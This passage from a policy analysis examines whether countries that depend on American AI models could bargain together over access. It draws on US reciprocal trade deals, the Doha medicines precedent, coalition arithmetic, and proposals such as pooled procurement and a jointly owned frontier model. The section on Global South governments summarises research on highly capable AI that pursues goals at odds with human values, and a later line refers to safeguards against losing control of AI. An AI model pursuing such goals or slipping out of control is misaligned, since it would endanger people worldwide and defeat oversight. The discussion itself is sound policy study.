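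The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives sees the Digital Omnibus as evidence that such pressure works. It argues that governments weaken their standards when companies threaten to take investment elsewhere. That is probably part of the explanation, but European companies also wanted relief from the AI Act. The omnibus postponed duties on many European businesses and kept those on OpenAI and Anthropic. If the US government had dictated the changes, it would more likely have wanted the reverse.

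American policy has also made the EU's duties easier to defend, much as the anthrax scare strengthened Brazil's case in 2001. As of 2026, the White House wants to test the most capable models before release, and its AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. Article 55 requires much the same. It is therefore hard for Washington to argue that such checks are a barrier to trade, though it can still argue that American agencies should be the ones to check American companies.

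## Could a coalition on AI access and rules hold together?

Canada and Brazil each acted alone when they faced American pressure over their digital rules. In 2001, the African Group, Brazil and India faced American pressure over medicines together, and Washington failed to split them. The countries that now depend on American AI could try the same approach, but they want different things from the United States, and several have already signed separate agreements.

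### Who wants what

| Group | Examples | What it can offer | What it mainly wants | Separate deal that might tempt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Machines, chemicals, memory, fabrication | Freedom to sell abroad | Exemption from American controls on its products |
| Large markets | EU, India, Brazil | Customers | A say in the rules | Early model access for its own agencies |
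| States with capital or energy | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Norway | Money, power, building sites | Chips and a share of the industry | Import licences for chips |
| Poorer countries | Kenya, Malawi, Bangladesh | Votes in the United Nations and, for some, minerals | Affordable access | Aid, or cheap access from one supplier |

Some countries belong in more than one row. Japan makes photoresist but is also a rich market, and Brazil has many customers but also many people who couldn't pay for a subscription.

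All four groups lost access to Fable on the same day in June 2026. They would all gain from published criteria for restrictions, notice before a cut-off and a way to object. One country can have these protections without taking anything from another, so they are the obvious place to start.

A coalition would be hard to hold together because its members want different things. The EU wants developers to test their models thoroughly, while the government of a country with few doctors or teachers may care more about getting a useful model quickly. Chip suppliers want to keep selling to China. Poorer countries want Chinese models to stay cheap and available, but some rich countries don't trust them in a power grid.

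Early access also differs from cheap medicine because one country can benefit partly at another's expense. Thai patients lost nothing when Brazil paid less for efavirenz. But if a South Korean bank gets a better model three months before a Brazilian competitor, part of its gain comes from the competitor having to wait. A government near the front of the queue therefore has some reason to keep the order unchanged.

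Something like this happened with Mythos, which European institutions had demanded access to. By early June, Anthropic had offered the EU access and OpenAI had given the European Commission access to a similar model, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Most of the world's governments and central banks still had access to neither model.

A rough calculation shows when a member should stay in a coalition. Let *B* be the value to it of the agreement the coalition is seeking, and *h* the chance that the others hold out long enough to get it. Let *T* be the value of a separate deal, and *k* the chance that Washington keeps its side. The member should stay if

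*hB* > *kT*

Suppose *B* is 10 and *T* is 6 (both numbers are invented), and the coalition wins only if all four groups stay in. Each group decides independently, and a group that stays in a losing coalition gets nothing.

| Chance that each of the other groups holds | Chance that all three hold (*h*) | Value of staying | Stay if the separate deal is certain (worth 6)? | Stay if it has a 70% chance of lasting (worth 4.2)? |
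|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 7.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 51% | 5.1 | No | Yes |
| 70% | 34% | 3.4 | No | No |

A coalition can therefore fail just because its members doubt each other, even if they would all prefer the joint agreement. But a coalition is easier to hold together when the separate deals available to its members are unreliable, and recent American deals have not been very reliable. Britain signed the first of President Trump's new trade deals in May 2025. The following January, Trump threatened a 25 percent tariff on all British goods because Britain did not support an American purchase of Greenland, then dropped the threat five days later, according to CFR's *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*.

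### What the American trade agreements ask for

In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner, then offered lower rates to governments that made deals. WITA's *A Great Wall Around China* lists nine finalised "Agreements on Reciprocal Trade" with Malaysia, Cambodia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Bangladesh, Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala. They share clauses that seem designed to contain China, though none mentions China by name.

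The Malaysian text, which Malaysia signed in October 2025, is a good example. The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) reproduces it. Several of its clauses matter for AI:

- Malaysia must "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and stop Malaysian businesses from undermining them.
- Malaysia may not require American companies to hand over "source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business there.
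- Malaysia must consult the United States before it signs a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests".
- If Malaysia signs a trade deal that does so and consultations fail, the United States may end the agreement and bring back its earlier tariff.

The phrase "other proprietary knowledge" would almost certainly cover model weights, but it is unclear whether older trade agreements cover them. The clause exempts public procurement, so Malaysia could still ask for a lot when its government buys AI.

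Taiwan, one of the four main chip suppliers, accepted a more specific duty. Its agreement commits it to align its semiconductor controls with the American foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology. That rule makes it hard for Taiwan to use its chokepoint against Washington.

Malaysia got very little on compute in return. If Washington decides that Malaysia is cooperating, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers export controls, but it doesn't have to. The American chip rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for both Malaysia and Indonesia, although each had signed an agreement with an export-control clause.

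Malaysia's government argued that critics were reading too much into the text. Its trade ministry said the deal was a defence against tariffs and left Malaysia's policy autonomy intact, according to The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025). Another clause requires Malaysia to match American import restrictions on third countries. Zafrul, then trade minister, said Malaysia only had to discuss such measures and act "if necessary", according to BRICS Info. The text partly supports him, since it refers to a "shared" security concern. But Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* notes that Zafrul acknowledged before leaving office that the arrangement was lopsided.

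### Signed, but not always in force

These agreements do not take effect when they are signed. Malaysia's requires both governments to certify that they have finished their legal procedures, and Malaysia never ratified it. Indonesia and Taiwan signed in February 2026 on similar terms. According to Kelley Drye's *U.S. Signs Trade Deals with Taiwan and Indonesia*, Taiwan's agreement takes effect the day after both sides confirm, and Indonesia's normally 90 days after. Britain's deal is explicitly not legally binding, though both governments have put parts of it into practice.

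On 20 February 2026, the day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs on which the deals rested. The Trump administration replaced them with a temporary 10 percent tariff, which could last 150 days without a vote in Congress and did not exempt countries with the new agreements. In Malaysia's agreement, the United States had reserved the right to bring back one of the tariffs that the court struck down, so that threat lost its force. Washington can still use other tariff laws.

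On 16 March, Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari, declared the agreement "null and void". Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs* says Malaysia is the only partner to have done so and that Johari then appeared to back down. At that point neither government had sent formal notice ending the agreement, according to RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026). Cambodia said it would go ahead with ratification. Wester and Snedden thought the ruling gave countries still negotiating more reason to wait.

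Thailand and Vietnam were among those countries. CSIS's *The Deal of the ART* attributes their delay largely to the economic security clauses. On 17 November 2026, Trump and Thailand's prime minister announced that their trade talks were substantially complete, but they had not signed the agreement. Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete'* (2026) reports that their statement gave no tariff rates. The new chip rule took effect two days later, and Thailand was among the countries it covered.

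### Are these the new TRIPS-plus deals?

As in the medicines dispute, Washington negotiates with one country at a time, offers access to its market, and asks for rules that it could not get from the countries as a group. WITA expects the same clauses to appear in future agreements, much as each patent deal set the minimum for the next. Argentina's agreement is literally a TRIPS-plus deal, since it requires changes to Argentine patent law.

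The new reciprocal trade agreements are less durable, however. Peru and Colombia accepted stricter patent rules in return for permanent tariff cuts that Congress had approved. The new agreements bypass Congress, and either Malaysia or the United States could leave the one between them with 180 days' notice. It also lets the United States add tariffs for economic or national security reasons. A government that gives up a policy in return for such a promise takes a bigger risk than Morocco did in 2004.

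In other ways the new clauses go further. A data exclusivity clause fixes a number of years, while an export-control clause can tie a country to a policy that Washington keeps changing. The words "in force" in Malaysia's text leave it unclear whether the country would have to follow later controls. The text also requires Malaysia to consult Washington before making digital agreements with others, which the patent deals of the early 2000s did not require of their signatories. That requirement could apply to joining a group that bargained over AI access.

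China's main multilateral offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined it and also signed Pax Silica, the American declaration on AI supply chains. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August, in which the State Department responded by telling 35 governments that they couldn't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

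Nobody outside the US government seems to know whether it sent the letter. The letter never mentions China, so its wording could cover a club of American allies as easily as a Chinese organisation. In 2001 the United States tried to buy off part of the medicines coalition, but it did not tell African governments to leave it.

China has less need for such a rule. Countries can download Chinese models without joining anything, so Beijing would gain little by making membership a condition of access unless it also stopped releasing them for download. A country can therefore easily combine a Chinese model with an American trade deal, at least until Washington objects.

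### Does the moral argument for AIDS drugs carry over?

The medicines coalition had a case anyone could understand, which was that people were dying because they couldn't afford a pill that was cheap to make. Patients could name the drug they needed, and politicians had to answer people who might die within a year.

Poor access to AI mostly does harm that is hard to see. A company grows more slowly, a laboratory finds a result later, or a student never gets a good tutor. People can't easily tell who would have been better off with Fable, and there is no visible movement comparable to the AIDS groups.

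Cyber defence is where a lack of access to AI could come closest to producing visible victims. In 2017 a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England. If criminals used AI to launch a similar attack on a hospital in Nairobi, and its staff couldn't use a defensive model that hospitals in Ohio had, people could identify the patients harmed and blame a decision made in Washington.

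But the same example shows why Washington has a better answer than the drug companies had. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help an attacker anywhere, while a generic drug taken in one country doesn't endanger people in another. The companies were defending their profits and the research those profits pay for, but American officials can argue that wider access would put other people's lives at risk. Few diplomats would find it hard to explain an objection to giving everyone access to Mythos, whereas the Swiss delegate at Doha struggled to explain an objection to medicines "for all".

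The moral case for wide access is also strongest for uses that least require a frontier model. A maths tutor or a translation service raises few security concerns, but an open-weight model can probably do those jobs. Frontier models matter most in work such as cyber security, where the objection to wide access is strongest.

Limited supply is another difficulty for a coalition. Indian factories could make more pills for Africa without taking any from American patients, but every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity. While chips are short, cheaper access for one country can mean less access for another.

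A better argument is based on fairness. People in Ghana use the same operating systems as people in California, so a model that finds flaws in those systems exposes both groups to the same danger. If only American companies can use it for defence, Ghana bears the risk and gets little of the protection. Indonesia made a similar complaint about flu viruses and vaccines. This argument supports giving the model to vetted defenders in every exposed country, or at least telling them promptly what it has found, which is a narrower demand than access for everyone.

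### Would Global South governments support stricter rules?

A campaign for access could also weaken safety rules. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) raises this concern about the Global South, the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The paper examines how these countries could affect the chance that highly capable AI, pursuing goals at odds with human values, causes a global catastrophe.

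Part of the paper's answer is that governments could regulate the activities that go into building a dangerous model. India might host the supercomputers that train one, developers in Singapore might modify an open-weight one, and companies in poorer countries might supply the workers who rate a model's answers during training. For example, the paper suggests higher minimum wages and taxes for the rating business, which would make dangerous models more expensive to build.

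A developer could get around that proposal by moving the work to a neighbouring country. Abungu and colleagues suggest that donors could reward governments that adopt it, but they concede that the leading AI companies might simply pay the higher cost.

Their answer also draws on history. They trace the Doha Declaration to the view, adopted by South Africa and other developing countries, that public health mattered more than patents. In the 2015 climate talks, India argued that poor countries needed room to grow, and the Paris Agreement asked rich countries to take the lead in cutting emissions. Abungu and colleagues conclude that the stories developing countries adopt about a problem can change international rules.

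The paper then applies this to AI. If the same countries come to believe that highly capable AI is essential for their development, they might support weaker international rules to get it sooner, and relax their own rules on personal data and labour to attract developers. The paper finds early signs of this belief, including a report that urged African countries to adopt AI on the grounds that even a fraction of its projected effect on growth would drastically reduce poverty.

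The warning is useful, but the paper gives too much credit to the story developing countries told in 2001. They also had Cipla's low price for generic HIV drugs, a bloc that stayed united, and a WTO that could not start a trade round without them. AI has no equivalent forum, so OpenAI could still release its next model even if every African government argued that safety mattered more than speed.

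A government could pursue both access and safety by asking for early access to models that have passed independent tests, and for the test results. Abungu and colleagues recommend including these countries in negotiations from the start and making sure their officials understand the dangers, because governments that have to fight to be included will distrust whatever the others agree. That seems right, though an official who fully understands the dangers may still decide that a country short of doctors needs the model now.

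### Joint action so far

Existing international efforts give countries places to talk but little to bargain with. Governments met in New Delhi in February 2026 for the fourth in a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. The summit declaration is not a treaty, and a country that ignores it loses no entitlements.

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first meeting was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. The panel can give a ministry in Nairobi an assessment of AI that doesn't come from a company selling it. Neither body can require a developer to test a model or to keep serving a foreign customer.

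A smaller network, including the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan, shares technical information about AI risks. Chatham House wants it to prepare for emergencies, with shared warnings and teams that can help across borders. This could spread some of the benefits of access without spreading the model. If British testers used Mythos to find a dangerous software flaw, they could warn a Kenyan bank that had never used the model, provided the terms of their own access allowed it.

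Canada has been the most prominent advocate of middle-power cooperation in general. In a January 2026 speech at Davos, quoted by Hague (2026), Prime Minister Mark Carney called for "building coalitions that work" issue by issue. McElroy (2026), in *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, links Carney's visit to Europe that September to the search for a way around American control of AI.

Several proposals would have Britain lead. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to advance cooperation that other middle powers increasingly saw as necessary. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) wants Britain to use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI. He thinks Britain needs the support of the United States and China to do this.

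Britain has the expertise for this, but it may be reluctant to lead a group that annoys Washington because it could lose its early access to American models. Its government testers see many of these models early, and they nearly lost that privilege in September. In July, Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered it unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain would have access to the most important capabilities.

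Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) is more pessimistic. It judges international coordination on AI "close to impossible" under present conditions, and advises governments and companies to prepare for a crisis that might change this. The medicines dispute supports that advice. The African Group and its allies submitted their full draft declaration in September 2001, before the anthrax letters embarrassed the United States over patents. If they had started writing after the letters, they would have had only a few weeks to agree on a text before ministers met at Doha.

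### Pooled procurement

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea combine some of their public purchasing. Each government would commit a fixed share of its spending in categories such as critical infrastructure, telecommunications, defence and robotics. Suppliers from each could bid for contracts in the others, and the guaranteed orders would help them raise money before they had a large market.

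EU public authorities buy roughly €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Half a percent of that is €10 billion, as much as the EU and its members have together offered for a planned set of large AI computing centres. Unlike new EU borrowing, procurement uses money that governments have already budgeted.

Because American companies are less established in AI for machines and infrastructure, Brookings wants the group to concentrate on that rather than buy a rival to Claude this way. China is already established there and accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The group would therefore sell mainly to hospitals and railway and power grid operators that care who controls the system and which country's law applies to it.

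Members would get access to shared computers, models and intellectual property in proportion to what they contributed. They could still work with American or Chinese companies, but a member that stopped contributing would lose that access. This adds a penalty for leaving to the earlier inequality. If the penalty is 2, a guaranteed separate deal worth 6 is effectively worth 4, so a member that expects 5.1 from staying will stay.

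Three willing governments could start a coalition with one project, so it doesn't depend on everybody joining. Brookings suggests beginning with Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots, which has 44 investors. It also points to Airbus, the European aircraft maker, as a joint venture that worked because it had capital, customers with binding orders and clear responsibility for delivery. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, held years of meetings about standards but never produced a serious competitor to the American cloud companies.

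Funding is still a problem. Brookings thinks the full programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible funding is tens of billions. Members would also have to keep paying for a product that may cost more than its competitors. If suppliers charged 20 percent more (a hypothetical figure), €10 billion of purchases would include a premium of about €1.7 billion, which a finance minister could be tempted to save each year.

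WTO procurement rules limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers, with exceptions for security. The United States could retaliate by tightening chip licences, and Noetra alone plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings recommends stockpiling chips and making it easy to move work between suppliers. Those measures would help a factory keep running during a dispute, but they wouldn't restore anyone's access to Fable.

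### A shared access agreement

A second design seeks access directly. Members would jointly ask Washington and the developers for published criteria, notice and exemptions for vetted defenders, and would agree to respond together if any of them lost access. Chatham House thinks a bloc could appeal to AI companies' desire for customers' trust and stable systems.

Under TRIPS, when Jordan gave American drug companies stronger protection, it had to give Swiss ones the same. Members of an access agreement could adopt a similar rule. Any member that got better terms would have to seek the same terms for the others, and could not accept conditions that excluded them.

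This design would take little more than diplomats' time, but it is the easiest to break up. Washington can offer the best separate deals to the members with the most leverage. It is hard to imagine Britain giving up early access for its testers because Kenya had none, or the Dutch stopping shipments of lithography machines to help a Brazilian bank get access. Without those two countries, the rest would have much less to bargain with.

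A modest coalition might survive if members agreed only to warn each other of new restrictions, publish the terms they accept and share what their testers find. Publishing the terms would at least let others see what everyone else was getting, which Morocco could not do in its trade talks. Washington could prevent even this by insisting that the terms stay secret.

### A jointly owned frontier model

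The most ambitious proposal is Leicht's $500 billion frontier model for allied democracies, which would mean they no longer had to ask for access. In an interview with Reed (2026) a week after the American ban began, Leicht said that European countries, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford it. Spread over four years, the cost would be roughly 0.4 percent of their combined annual output.

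Governments have promised sums of this size before. Japan alone agreed to invest $550 billion in American industries in return for lower tariffs. Japan would get half of the proceeds until it had recovered its money and 10 percent afterwards, so the investment isn't a gift. But the deal suggests that what's missing is pressure as immediate as the threat of a tariff.

Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen. Treasuries would have to borrow for a speculative product with no clear customers. The group would also need something like three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, about a hundred times as many as Noetra plans to use. The United States could block Nvidia from selling them. The group's researchers would want American coding agents too, at least at first. Washington could also threaten tariffs or reduce intelligence cooperation with any member that took part.

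A few large contributors would have to pay most of the cost, so losing one of them to a separate deal could do a lot of damage. If Japan were paying a quarter and left in exchange for guaranteed access to American models, the others would have to find another $125 billion. Members would find it easiest to leave at the beginning and hardest near the end, when they had already bought the chips.

| Design | Cost | Exposure to separate deals | Who could enforce it |
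|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled procurement | Hundreds of billions of dollars in full, but it can start small | Moderate, because a few members can begin alone | Members, through contracts and loss of shared benefits |
| Shared access agreement | Low | High, because the strongest members have the best offers | Nobody, unless the United States accepts binding terms |
| Joint frontier model | About $500 billion over four years | High until the members have the chips | Members, once they hold the weights |

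Unlike the other designs, a finished model would give its owners a system that Washington could not switch off. Leicht argues that every cheaper strategy is a bet, for instance that open-weight models will stay close to the frontier or that the United States will stay reasonable. Poorer countries such as Kenya and Bangladesh, which are not on the list of likely owners, would still depend on somebody else's decision. The owners could release the weights to everyone, but then each government would have a reason to let the others pay for the model.

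Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. On that estimate, the price had reached roughly $600 billion by December 2026.
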